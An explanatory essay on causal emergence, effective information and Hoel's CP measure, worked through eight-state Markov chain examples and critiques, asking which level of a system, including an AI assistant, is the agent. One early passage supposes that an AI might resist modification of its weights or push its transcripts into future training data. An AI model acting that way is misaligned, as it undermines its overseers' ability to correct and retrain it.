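# Coarse-graining and causal emergence as ways to decide which level of a system is the agent

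## What it means to ask which level is the agent

In the ordinary scientific sense, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Animals, people and firms are the usual examples. Each can also be described in other ways. A person is also a body, a network of neurons and a collection of molecules, and a firm is also a set of departments and a payroll. Most scientists choose among such descriptions by habit. Since the early 2000s, researchers from neuroscience, information theory and machine learning have tried to choose by calculation instead. They take the finest description of a system in use, called the *micro level*, compute coarser descriptions from it, called *macro levels*, and score the results. They hope to use the scores to find the level, if any, at which the system contains an agent.

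### A thermostat and an AI assistant

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches on a heater when the temperature falls below a set point. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses it as the simplest case on a scale of agency, since its action depends only on the present reading. Even in this case, it is unclear which object would be the agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists the choices an observer has to make before judging whether a system is an agent. One is where to draw the system's boundary, which could enclose only the casing on the wall or the heater as well. Another is what counts as a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the description "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits "roll down the hill". The paper concludes that every judgment about agency is relative to a set of such choices,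 which it calls a reference frame.

The agent is harder to identify in an AI assistant, because people already use "AI" for several different things. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that define a language model. Many machines run those weights at once, in many conversations. Within a conversation, the model writes as a character, usually a helpful assistant. An operator may also set several running copies to work on one task as a team.

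Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates that philosophers have proposed. They report that David Chalmers rejects the weights because they are an abstract object, do not change during a conversation, and produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Hardware is no better a candidate, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive steps of one conversation, while a single chip works on many conversations in parallel. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers settles on a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread. This entity persists even if the operator switches to a different model halfway through.

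Beckmann and Butlin count two minds across the switch where Chalmers counts one, because a model carries internal signals forward from word to word as it writes, and only the same model can use them. In their example, Anthropic's model Claude is asked to write a line that rhymes with one ending in "grab it". Claude forms a representation of the word "rabbit" before it begins the line, and that representation steers the line to its end. A replacement model that takes over after the words "His hunger" receives the text but not the representation, and may well end the line with "habit" instead. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no mind lasts through the conversation, because too little connects the steps of computation for anything to persist.

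A character, or persona, does not correspond one-to-one with a model, a session or an agent. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that one model can support many personas. One persona can also appear in separate sessions, and two agents with the same persona can accumulate different memories.

The choice of level has practical consequences. According to *The artificial self*, an AI that understands itself to be its weights might try to prevent anyone from modifying them, while one that understands itself to be the character might care more about getting its transcripts into the next model's training data. A collective of instances might sacrifice some of its members, as a hive does with bees. *The Pando Problem* raises the same difficulty for research on AI deception, because saying that an AI is scheming implies that some particular thing is scheming. We don't usually face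 this question with people, since we can say that someone climbed a mountain without specifying whether the body or the mind did it.

### Grain, border and goals

These disputes confuse three questions that have separate answers. The first is about *grain*, or how finely to describe the system in space, time or states. A thermostat can be described as a lattice of atoms, a circuit, or a device with two states, "on" and "off". The second is about the *border*, or which parts belong to the candidate agent and which belong to its surroundings. The third is about *goals*, or whether the thing with that grain and border pursues anything at all.

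Researchers often fix one of the three by assumption, usually the boundary. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) complain that studies of biological or informational subsystems typically take the boundary for granted. Abel and colleagues illustrate why it matters with a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. One can count the whole network and its random number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers, and the choice can change quantities such as the agent's optimal policy.

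Deciding where a system's boundary lies leaves open the question of its goals. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) describes agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and proposes a test only for being an entity, which is that every part must make every other part more probable. Soap bubbles hold together as objects and pass this test, but Biehl does not count them as agents. *Models differ in identity propensities* makes a similar separation in experiments on how language models understand themselves. The experimenters varied the boundary of the self (instance, weights, all running instances, the model family, the character, or the model plus its memory and tools) independently of the kind of agency, from mere mechanism to full personhood.

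The questions are separate, but an answer to one can change the answer to another. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, so it fails the test. But if we widen the system's boundary to include the design process, the same device and its design process together pass, because the designers would probably have built a different thermostat had they known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) is generally not an agent, but that the training process that produced it is.

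We should therefore ask which of the three questions each formal tool addresses. A high score for a coarse description is evidence about grain, but treating it as evidence about agency requires further argument about border and goals.

### A chain with eight states

A *state* is one complete configuration of a system at a chosen level of description. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses a system with eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the system has a 1/7 chance of being in each of those seven states at the next time step, including the one it is already in. Once in state 8, it stays there.

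The *transition matrix* gives the probability of each next state from each present state. Here it has eight rows and eight columns. The first seven rows are identical, with 1/7 in each of the first seven columns and 0 in the eighth, and the last row is seven zeros followed by a 1. These probabilities depend only on the present state, so the process is *memoryless*, or a Markov chain.

A *coarse-graining* is a rule that groups many micro states or parts into one macro state or part. For example, we can group states 1 to 7 as A and leave state 8 on its own as B. Averaging over the members of each group gives the matrix for the new description. Every member of A moves to some member of A, so A leads to A with probability 1, and B leads to B with probability 1. The new description has no noise, because the system stays in whichever of the two states it starts in.

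Other groupings of the same chain do much worse. Let C be states 1 to 4 and D be states 5 to 8. Each state in C stays within C with probability 4/7. States 5, 6 and 7 move to C with probability 4/7 and state 8 never does, so the average probability of moving from D to C is 3/7.

| Grouping | Present state | Probability of moving to the first group | Probability of moving to the second group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
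| A = 1–7, B = 8 | A | 1 | 0 |
| | B | 0 | 1 |
| C = 1–4, D = 5–8 | C | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| | D | 3/7 | 4/7 |

Under the second grouping the next state is little better than a coin toss, although the underlying system is exactly the same.

Both macro descriptions *supervene* on the micro level, which means that the system's micro state determines its macro state under each description. If the system is in state 3, it is in A. The reverse does not hold, since a system in A could be in any of seven micro states. Coarse-graining can also group a system's parts and steps in time. For example, Albantakis and colleagues study a simulated creature with a "brain" of 72 logic gates. They box most of the gates into five larger units of 10 to 17 gates each, and read each box's output at every fourth tick.

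### Bits, and the difference between watching and setting

Most of the tools measure uncertainty in bits. The *entropy* of a variable is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over its possible values and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a system with eight equally likely states has 3 bits. When the eight-state chain is in state 3, seven next states are equally likely, which leaves about 2.81 bits of uncertainty. There is no uncertainty about the next state when the chain is in state 8.

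*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a room is cold half the time when a thermostat takes a reading. If the thermostat works perfectly, the reading determines whether the heater is on, so the reading and the heater's state share 1 bit. If the thermostat has a 10% chance of responding wrongly to either reading, they share about 0.53 bits. If the heater is stuck on, its state is already certain, so they share 0 bits.

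None of this is about causes yet. In a house with a working thermostat, the heater is mostly on when the room is cold, so someone who saw only the records might conclude that heaters cool rooms. To find out what the heater does, we can bypass the thermostat, switch the heater on by hand and see what happens. Researchers call this an *intervention* and write it as do(heater = on), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

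The eight-state chain shows why the distinction matters for these tools. If the chain starts in state 3, it never reaches state 8, so no amount of observation can reveal the last row of the matrix. Finding that row requires setting the state to 8, written do(state = 8). Hoel therefore sets each state from outside with equal probability, by analogy with a randomised trial, and calculates the mutual information between the states he sets and the states that follow. This quantity, *effective information*, is a little over half a bit for the eight micro states and one bit for A and B.

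Intervening on a macro state is more awkward, because putting the system into A means putting it into some particular micro state. Hoel therefore defines do(A) as an average over the seven micro states in A. All seven have the same effect, so the average is accurate for each of them. The micro states in D have different effects, since the system certainly stays in D from state 8 but probably leaves from state 5, and the 3/7 in the table is wrong for both. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, argues that Hoel's account leads to macro interventions with significant ambiguity of this general sort.

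### How many levels there are to search

Three states can be grouped in five ways: all separate, all together, or two together and one apart, which can be done in three ways. Four states allow 15 groupings, five allow 52 and eight allow 4,140. These counts are called the Bell numbers, and they grow faster than exponentially. A network of only ten on–off switches has 1,024 states, which can be grouped in more ways than any computer could list. The choice of border multiplies the possibilities, because any of the 1,023 non-empty sets of switches might be the candidate agent.

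In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) can check every grouping of an eight-state system by brute force, but they have to sample for larger systems. They assume that the transition matrix is known exactly, which it rarely is for systems of practical interest. They find that most groupings are useless. If someone grouped the parts of a computer at random, most of the resulting variables would average over unrelated transistors, and the causal relations between those variables would be muddled. A few groupings, such as the machine code or the operating system, make it clear how the computer works.

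### What is left for the agent to do

The old philosophical problem of causal exclusion motivates the search. The present micro state, together with the laws of physics, fixes the next micro state, or at least its probabilities. Because the macro state supervenes on the micro state, this also fixes the next macro state. If a person's neurons (or atoms) already account for the arm going up, the person's intention looks like a second cause for an event that needed only one. Agents are macro things, so they seem never to do anything. Biehl says bluntly that either the laws of physics do not determine everything or agents do not exist. He adds that volumes of space containing humans are nonetheless much more dangerous than volumes without them, and that it should be possible to say what the difference is.

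Hoel argues that a macro description of a system can be causally better than the micro one. In such cases of causal emergence, the macro description scores higher, here on effective information. In Quanta Magazine's 2017 article *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Hoel called causal emergence a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". One illustration uses two groups of ten neurons, with noisy links from the first to the second. If six neurons in the first group fire, about six in the second will fire, but which six is close to random. The number firing in the first group therefore predicts the number firing in the second far better than the first group's exact pattern predicts the second's. On Hoel's view, the count is then the better causal description as well as the shorter one, and the same may hold for desires and beliefs.

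The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Quanta Magazine that it was hard to find anything in Hoel's argument that the most orthodox reductionist would dispute, since everyone agrees that higher levels are useful for prediction. Aaronson accepts at least the phrase "higher-level causation", having titled a blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. Some physicists object to the noise itself, which they regard as a name for whatever a model has left out. If a hidden variable determined each jump among states 1 to 7, a description that included it would have no randomness to average away. Albantakis replied that even perfect knowledge of the universe's microscopic state would leave open which groups of elements make up entities, and that causation picks them out.

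That reply changes the question from grain to border, and effective information alone offers little help in drawing the border. Hoel suggested to Quanta Magazine that the measure might also pick out the natural scales of rocks, tsunamis and planets. Similarly, in the eight-state chain, A and B score higher than the eight states beneath them, even though the chain has no goal and no surroundings to act on.

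## Effective information and the first theory of causal emergence

Hoel first compared levels by effective information (EI) in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), written with Albantakis and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. His doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), describes the problem that led to this work. Neuroscientists record activity from whole brain regions, columns of cells, single neurons and synapses, and the scale they choose can determine whether an event appears to contain a lot of information or none. The three researchers built small systems and specified every micro mechanism completely, which also fixed what happened at the macro level. EI could still be highest at a macro level, whether they grouped a system's parts, its time steps or both.

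### From a transition matrix to a score

Each row of a transition matrix gives the results of setting one state. When an experimenter sets all n states equally often, as EI requires, the average of the rows is the best forecast for someone who knows that an intervention took place but not which one. The further a row lies from that average, the more difference it makes to set that state instead of another. EI is the mean of these distances:

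EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(row i ‖ average row)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. EI also equals the entropy of the average row minus the average entropy of the rows, which is often quicker to compute.

In the eight-state chain, the average row puts 1/8 on every state. Setting state 8 makes a large difference, worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Setting state 3 only rules out state 8, which is worth log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, and the same is true of the other six noisy states. The mean over all eight is 0.544 bits. By the quicker route, it is 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7, which gives the same number. (Hoel prints 0.55.)

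The experimenter then chooses a grouping, rewrites the matrix for it, gives every macro state equal probability and repeats the calculation. For the grouping into A (states 1 to 7) and B (state 8), the average row gives A and B probability one half each, while each actual row gives one of them probability 1, so EI is 1 bit. For the poor grouping into C (states 1 to 4) and D (states 5 to 8), EI is about 0.015 bits. After trying every grouping, the experimenter keeps the one with the highest EI. If it is a macro description, the system shows causal emergence on this measure, and the amount is the macro EI minus the micro EI, here 0.456 bits.

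When the coarse-graining merges parts as well as states, the experimenter also has to decide which combinations of the original parts' states count as each state of the merged part. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues work through an example from the 2013 paper in their survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023). The example has four noisy on–off switches, in two pairs that influence each other, and a micro EI of 1.15 bits. Treating each pair as a single switch raises EI to 1.55 bits under one rule for which combinations count as "on", and lowers it to 0.18 bits under another.

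Yuan and colleagues also defend the equal weights, arguing that with them EI depends only on the transition matrix. Any other weights would make the score reflect both the system's mechanism and the behavior of whatever is driving it.

### Determinism, degeneracy and size

EI can be low for two reasons. One is noise, when a single state leads to several possible successors. The other is convergence, when several states lead to the same successor, so that the outcome doesn't reveal where the system started. Hoel measures the absence of noise as *determinism* and the amount of convergence as *degeneracy*:

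determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the rows) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the average row) / log₂ n

Subtracting degeneracy from determinism gives *effectiveness*, which lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only if every state leads to exactly one successor and no two states share a successor. Hoel calls log₂ n the *size* of the system, and the whole measure reduces to

EI = size × effectiveness

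Size matters because a cause with more settings can have more control over its effect. A light switch that works perfectly has an EI of 1 bit. A dial with 256 settings, each producing its own level of brightness, has an EI of 8 bits, although its effectiveness is no higher than the switch's.

Grouping states always reduces size, so a macro description has higher EI only if effectiveness rises by a larger factor than size falls. In the eight-state chain, size falls by a factor of three, from 3 bits to 1, while effectiveness rises by a factor of about five and a half, from 0.18 to 1.

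Grouping states can raise EI even when the members of a group behave differently. Hoel gives a second eight-state chain in which the first seven states all have different transition probabilities, but none of them leads to state 8. Its micro EI is 0.81 bits, and grouping the seven still gives 1 bit. The gap can also be much larger. If a chain has 1,023 states that lead at random to one another and a single state that always stays put, its micro EI is only about 0.011 bits, while grouping the 1,023 into one macro state still gives 1 bit.

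Causal emergence can occur without noise. Hoel's example is a network of six AND gates, each of which turns on only if both of its inputs were on at the previous step. The network has 64 states and no randomness, but different states often lead to the same next state, so degeneracy is 0.59 and EI is 2.43 bits. The best macro description has an EI of 3 bits.

These figures follow if the gates form a ring of three pairs, with both gates in each pair taking input from both gates in the pair before. Both gates in a pair turn on if the preceding pair was fully on, and otherwise turn off. Of a pair's four possible states, the three with at least one gate off therefore have the same effect. When every micro state has equal weight, a pair is fully on a quarter of the time, and each pair passes on about 0.81 bits. If we group the three equivalent states as "off", each pair copies the one before it.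 When "on" and "off" have equal weight, each pair then passes on a full bit.

Aaronson uses a deterministic variant of the eight-state chain, in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1. Its EI is as low as that of Hoel's noisy version, but entirely because of convergence.

| System and description | Size (bits) | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-state chain, all states | 3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.544 |
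| Eight-state chain, A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eight-state chain, C and D | 1 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Aaronson's variant, all states | 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.544 |
| AND gates, all states | 6 | 1 | 0.59 | 2.43 |
| AND gates, as three pairs | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

### Aaronson's objection

Aaronson regards the increase in EI as a normalisation trick. EI is mutual information, which depends on how often the system starts in each state. At the micro level, Hoel gives each of the eight states a weight of 1/8. Seven of those states belong to A, so A has a total weight of 7/8 and B has 1/8. At the macro level, Hoel instead gives A and B a weight of 1/2 each. Aaronson argues that a fair comparison should use the same distribution at both levels, which means adding up the micro weights to get the macro ones.

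If we do that, the macro value is (7/8) log₂(8/7) + (1/8) log₂ 8, which is 0.544 bits, exactly the micro value. Conversely, Hoel's macro experiment sets state 8 half the time and divides the other half equally among states 1 to 7. With those weights, the micro description also has 1 bit of effective information.

| How often the experimenter sets each state | Micro description | Macro description |
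| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 for each state (so 7/8 for A and 1/8 for B) | 0.544 bits | 0.544 bits |
| 1/14 for each of states 1 to 7, 1/2 for state 8 (so 1/2 each for A and B) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

There is no emergence within either row. It appears only when we compare the micro figure from the first row with the macro figure from the second, as we do when we compare EI across levels. The same is true of the AND gates. If all 64 states have equal weight, each pair is "off" three quarters of the time, and the three-pair description has 2.43 bits, the same as the full network.

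The *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory, shows that these examples are typical. If we compute one variable from another, the computed variable can't contain more information about a third variable than the original does, because anyone who has the original can do the computation. The present and next macro states are each a function of the micro state at the same time, so they share at most as much information with each other as the two micro states do. This holds for any weights, but Aaronson notes that the proof assumes both levels use the same ones. EI doesn't violate the theorem, because Hoel changes the weights between levels.

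### What Hoel's reply rescues

In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel (2021) replied that each level should have its own interventions. On Aaronson's proposal, he argued, we couldn't say how strongly a light switch controls a bulb without counting the atomic arrangements that make up "up" and "down". Experimenters instead flip the switch up half the time and down half the time, and the result should describe the switch without reference to its atoms.

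This is a good defence of the macro score, since one bit is the sensible answer to how well A and B control what happens next. But the same reasoning undermines the micro score, which is 0.544 bits because A contains seven times as many micro states as B and so gets seven times the weight. If counting microscopic arrangements is a bad way to weigh interventions on a light switch, it is hard to see why a low score calculated that way should count against the micro level. In the chain with 1,024 states, the micro score falls almost to zero only because the model has so many states that all do the same thing.

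Hoel's second defence compares a system to a noisy communication channel and a macro level to an error-correcting code. The engineer Claude Shannon showed that a sender can communicate reliably over a noisy channel by choosing signals that the receiver can tell apart despite the noise. Hoel illustrates this with a four-state system, in which three states lead at random to one another and the fourth always leads back to itself. A sender who uses all four states as separate signals tries to send two bits per step, but only 0.81 bits get through, with many errors. If the sender instead treats the three noisy states as one signal, each step carries one bit without error, so a twelve-bit message takes twelve steps instead of six but arrives intact.

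The analogy is sound, and it explains why engineers and scientists so often prefer coarse variables. It also limits what coarse-graining can achieve, because no macro description can exceed the channel's *capacity*, as Hoel accepts. Shannon defined capacity as the most information a channel can carry under the best choice of input weights, and here the inputs are micro states. The eight-state chain has a capacity of 1 bit. Interventions on A and B reach it, and so does a micro experimenter who sets the chain to state 8 half the time. Coarse-graining is a convenient way to find good interventions that were all already available at the micro level.

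A more modest version of the theory takes into account which interventions are available. Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, consider a person who can't precisely set a dimmer switch or judge the brightness of the lamp it controls. When both errors are small, the full range of the dial has a higher EI than its two end positions alone. When the errors are large, the intermediate settings become nearly useless, and using only "fully up" and "fully down" gives the higher EI. Chvykov and Hoel conclude that the best causal model is one that matches the interventions a person can make. Aaronson's objection has little force against this claim, because the best level now depends on who is intervening and with what tools, as well as on the system.

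Hoel has since conceded part of the point. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Comolatti and Hoel report that overall EI shows no causal emergence when it is calculated from the frequencies with which states actually occur, and they credit Aaronson with raising this possible criticism. They answer that mutual information is not traditionally a measure of causation, and that other measures do increase at macro levels under the same frequencies. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) accepts that a theory of causal emergence should not depend on EI's assumptions, and replaces EI with the CP score.

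### Better explanations or new causes

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, grants that EI measures something useful but argues that Hoel has shown *epistemic* emergence, in which the higher level only gives us better explanations or predictions. Philosophers distinguish this from *ontological* emergence, in which something new exists at the higher level.

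The argument depends on how EI defines causation. Hoel follows the interventionist tradition, in which X causes Y if changing X would change Y. Dewhurst points out that James Woodward's version, the best known in philosophy, is about how scientists explain and control things, and leaves open what causal powers exist in the world. A high EI means that our interventions have reliable effects, but it doesn't follow that the macro state has a power its micro states lack.

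Dewhurst adds that no one can intervene on a macro state alone. The micro level fixes the macro level, so changing the macro state also requires changing the micro state. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it disturbs more than its target. If intervening on A produced extra causal power, there should be a corresponding change among states 1 to 7, since the experimenter has just set one of them. But regrouping the states changes only our description of the system.

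The figures for the eight-state chain support Dewhurst. An experimenter who sets state 8 half the time gets 1 bit under either description, so the macro description adds no causal influence that the micro one lacks. Hoel may not disagree much. He writes that his theory is compatible with proposals for truly new laws at higher levels, which suggests he doesn't claim to have found any.

Dewhurst compares macro levels to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls *real patterns*, regularities that allow a more efficient description than listing every detail. People with different interests may look for different patterns, but which patterns allow such a description is a matter of fact, so Dewhurst does not conclude that macro levels are arbitrary. EI could be a formal way to find these patterns. On this reading, a person's intention to raise an arm may be the best thing to know if we want to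 predict whether the arm will rise, or to change if we want to control it. The intention would still not be a second cause working alongside the neurons, so the puzzle of causal exclusion remains unsolved.

### When a macro intervention has no definite meaning

Comparing levels also depends on macro interventions, which are ambiguous for groups like D, whose members have different effects. In a smaller system with states x, y and z, x always leads to z, while y and z always stay where they are. If we group x and y as G, averaging over them gives a probability of 1/2 that the system stays in G, but no actual intervention has that effect. The system always leaves G if the experimenter sets it to x, and never leaves if they set it to y. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives a medical case with the same structure. A patient can have a medium level of total cholesterol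 with medium amounts of both LDL and HDL, or with high LDL and low HDL. LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, so "give the patient a medium level" could mean treatments with quite different results.

Yuan and colleagues report this ambiguity as a criticism of Hoel's theory, and add that the result may depend on whether we group states before or after letting time pass. In the three-state system, the macro matrix gives a probability of 1/2 of remaining in G at each step, and so 1/4 after two steps. But if we run the micro system for two steps and then group its states, we get the correct probability, which is still 1/2 because a system in y never leaves it.

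Maximising EI does not remove such errors, and can even favour them. Suppose we alter the eight-state chain so that state 7 has a 1/10 chance of moving to state 8, and otherwise moves at random among states 1 to 7 as before. A three-state description that keeps state 7 separate (states 1 to 6, state 7, state 8) is exact, and its EI is about 0.79 bits. The old two-state description is now wrong about every state in A, because it gives each a 1/70 chance of moving to B, when the true chance is 1/10 for state 7 and zero for the rest. Yet its EI is about 0.95 bits, so maximising EI rules out the exact description.

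*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still follows the convention of averaging with equal weights, both across macro states and across the micro states within each group. Other researchers have tried to reduce the problems this causes. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later methods maximise EI only among macro descriptions that also predict the micro states to a chosen accuracy. Some such condition seems necessary, because a description should not be selected simply because it ignores differences that matter.

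### Clocks, lookup tables and planners

If a search finds an unambiguous grouping with the highest EI, we know the grain at which interventions have the most distinct effects within the system whose matrix we started with. But we had to choose that system first, and EI is a poor guide to the choice because it adds up across unrelated things. A clock hand that steps around four positions has an EI of 2 bits, the maximum for four states. Two such clocks in different cities, treated as one system with 16 states, have an EI of 4 bits. The higher score is no reason to think the two clocks form a single thing. Integrated information, which Tononi developed as part of a theory of consciousness, adds a test of whether the parts depend on one another.

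Hoel allows a macro model to leave out states or parts. In one of his examples, six of eight states lead at random to any of the eight, and each of the other two always leads back to itself. The full system has an EI of 0.63 bits, while the two stable states alone have 1 bit. This is a good reason to concentrate on the stable states when trying to control the system, but it doesn't show that the other six are outside the system.

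EI has no term for goals either. A lookup table that pairs each of 256 questions with a different answer has an EI of 8 bits. A program that worked out the same answers by planning ahead and comparing consequences would have the same transition matrix if described only by its questions and answers, so it would have the same EI. A finer description that included the program's internal steps could give a different EI, but EI would still measure only how distinctly each state leads to the next.

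Pursuing a goal can even lower EI. A perfect thermostat, for example, brings a room to 20° within an hour, whether the room starts out cold, hot or already at 20°. If we treat the room and thermostat as one system and describe it by the room's temperature once an hour, all three states lead to the same one. Degeneracy is then at its maximum and EI is zero, however we group the states. If we treat the thermostat alone as the system, a "cold" reading switches the heater on and a "warm" reading switches it off, so EI is 1 bit.

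## The 2025 revision: causal contributions at many scales

Hoel released a revised theory in March 2025 as *Causal Emergence 2.0*, and the journal Patterns published it the following January. In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) gives two reasons for replacing EI. It relies on equal weights, which Aaronson and others had criticised, and the old theory picked a single scale and ignored the rest. Engineers describe a computer by its circuits, its machine code or its operating system, and it seems odd that only one of these could matter to how the machine works. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, an account of the later work in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel says the selection of a single scale was the part of the old theory that bothered him most.

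### Sufficiency and necessity

The revised theory starts from two properties of a cause. *Sufficiency* is the probability that the effect follows when the cause occurs. *Necessity* is one minus the probability that the effect follows when some other cause occurs instead:

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | any cause except c)

In the eight-state chain, state 3 leads to state 5 with probability 1/7, so its sufficiency for that effect is 1/7. To find its necessity, we set the chain to each of the other seven states equally often. Six of them lead to state 5 with probability 1/7 and state 8 never does, so the average probability is 6/49 and the necessity is 1 − 6/49 = 43/49. State 8 is both fully sufficient and fully necessary for the chain to be in state 8 at the next step.

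The score for a whole description, called CP (for "causal primitives"), is sufficiency plus necessity minus one, averaged over all transitions, weighted by how often each occurs. For the eight micro states, CP is 1/7. Comolatti and Hoel (2025) point out in *Consilience in Causation* that the philosopher Ellery Eells had already proposed the same quantity as a measure of how much a cause raises the probability of its effect.

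Hoel also calculates CP from entropies. Determinism then takes the place of sufficiency, and *specificity*, which is one minus degeneracy, takes the place of necessity:

CP = determinism + specificity − 1

This entropy form is what the first theory called "effectiveness", which is EI without the size term. For the eight micro states it is 0.181. The two forms usually rise and fall together, but Aaronson's objection affects them differently.

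### Climbing from micro to macro

Hoel follows a path from the micro level upwards instead of looking for one best scale. Each step merges some of the groups from the step before, and the increase in CP at that step counts as the new scale's *causal contribution*. The path ends at the scale with the highest CP, or at the one that merges least if several tie. He takes the longest route to that endpoint.

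Hoel also discards groupings that misdescribe the system. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, he starts the chain in every possible state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and rejects the macro description if its probabilities differ at all from the micro ones. EI could favour macro descriptions that average over group members with different effects, and this check rules them out. Hoel doesn't think passing it is enough for emergence, since an accurate macro description may still make no causal contribution.

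In the eight-state chain, the path merges states 1 to 7 one at a time and leaves state 8 alone. The table gives the entropy form, weighting the states of each description equally.

| States in the description | Information (bits) | log₂ of the number of states | CP | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.544 | 3 | 0.181 | |
| 7 | 0.592 | 2.81 | 0.211 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 0.650 | 2.58 | 0.251 | 0.041 |
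| 5 | 0.722 | 2.32 | 0.311 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 2 | 0.406 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 1.58 | 0.579 | 0.174 |
| 2 (A and B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.421 |

The gains add up to 0.82, the chain's total causal emergence on this measure. About half of it comes from the last merge, so in Hoel's terms the chain is "top-heavy".

*Emergent complexity* measures how evenly the gains are spread along the path. Hoel divides each gain by the total, so that the shares sum to one, and takes the entropy of the shares. The result is zero if a single step supplies all the gain, and log₂ L if all L steps contribute equally. For this chain it is 1.99 bits, out of a possible 2.58.

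Hoel compares two other eight-state systems, each with two groups of four states. In the first, the members of each group are interchangeable, and emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group differs from the others, so the largest gain comes earlier in the path, and emergent complexity is 2.56 bits (2.07 in the preprint). He regards the second system as more complex because its intermediate scales make a larger causal contribution.

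The eight-state chain shows a weakness in this reading. States 1 to 7 are interchangeable, so merging states 1 and 2 while leaving 3 to 7 separate is arbitrary. That merge still has a contribution of 0.030, and merges like it account for about half of the total gain. An emergent complexity of almost two bits therefore doesn't show that the chain has intermediate levels in any ordinary sense.

### Searching every grouping

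A single path leaves out most of the ways to group a system's states. In October 2025, Jansma and Hoel extended the method to all of them. A grouping's contribution is the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP among the finer groupings that can be merged to form it. They drop groupings with no positive contribution and call the rest the *emergent hierarchy*.

The paper's smallest example has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle and two sinks. Of the 52 possible scales, only the micro level and four groupings contribute. The three-state description made up of source, cycle and sink contributes the most, and it is also the one a person would probably choose. A six-state example shows how much the choice of grouping matters, even between descriptions with the same number of states. The micro level has a CP of 0.63. One three-state description, which puts the states into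 suitable pairs, raises it to 0.84, while another lowers it to 0.13.

They could also build systems with only one contributing macro scale. These systems are made mainly from rings of states, in which the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to the next. Merging only part of a ring lowers CP because the new group combines states that are likely to leave it at the next step with states that aren't. Merging the whole ring raises CP sharply because the resulting single state always leads to itself. A seven-state system built from such rings has 877 possible scales, but only one macro scale contributes.

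The method is much less selective on the eight-state chain. Any grouping that keeps state 8 apart has a higher CP than every grouping that subdivides it, because CP here depends only on how many groups the other seven states form. Seven states can be grouped in 877 ways, so the hierarchy contains at least 877 of the 4,140 scales, including the micro level. Jansma and Hoel's second complexity measure is low when many groupings at one level contribute equally, as they do here, but it leaves all of them in the hierarchy.

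The Intrinsic Perspective compares this apportioning to cutting up a pie fairly. The comparison works along a single path, where the micro score and the later gains add up to the final CP, but it fails over all groupings. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions need not sum to 1, the highest possible CP, but say that in practice the sum reflects the total possible CP. In the eight-state chain, those 877 contributions alone sum to about 67. They are better read as a list of improvements, many of which are the same improvement under different groupings. Jansma and Hoel also mention other ways of dividing the total that would preserve it.

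Jansma and Hoel also dropped the check for faithful descriptions, reporting without data that it made no significant difference. That may be true of their examples, but without the check, the revised theory again allows the ambiguous macro interventions that critics objected to in the first theory.

### Does the score depend on the weights?

Hoel still recommends equal weights at every scale, for the reason he gave with the light switch. But he and Jansma say that emergence no longer requires them. In the entropy form this is true, though not for a reason that helps the theory. Writing out determinism and specificity gives

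CP = [H(next state) − H(next state, given the present one)] / log₂ n

The numerator is the mutual information between the present and next states, so CP is that information divided by the logarithm of the number of states in the description. If we use matching weights, as Aaronson asked, grouping states can't increase the information, but it does shrink the divisor.

| Description | Weights | Information (bits) | Divisor | CP |
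| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight states | 1/8 each | 0.544 | 3 | 0.181 |
| A and B | 7/8 and 1/8 | 0.544 | 1 | 0.544 |

The macro description predicts exactly as much as the micro description, but its score is three times as high because it has fewer states. The same thing happens in Hoel's system with two interchangeable groups of four. He reports a CP of 0.14 for the eight micro states and 0.41 for the two groups. Multiplying each CP by the base-2 logarithm of the number of states (3 and 1) gives the same 0.41 bits, apart from rounding.

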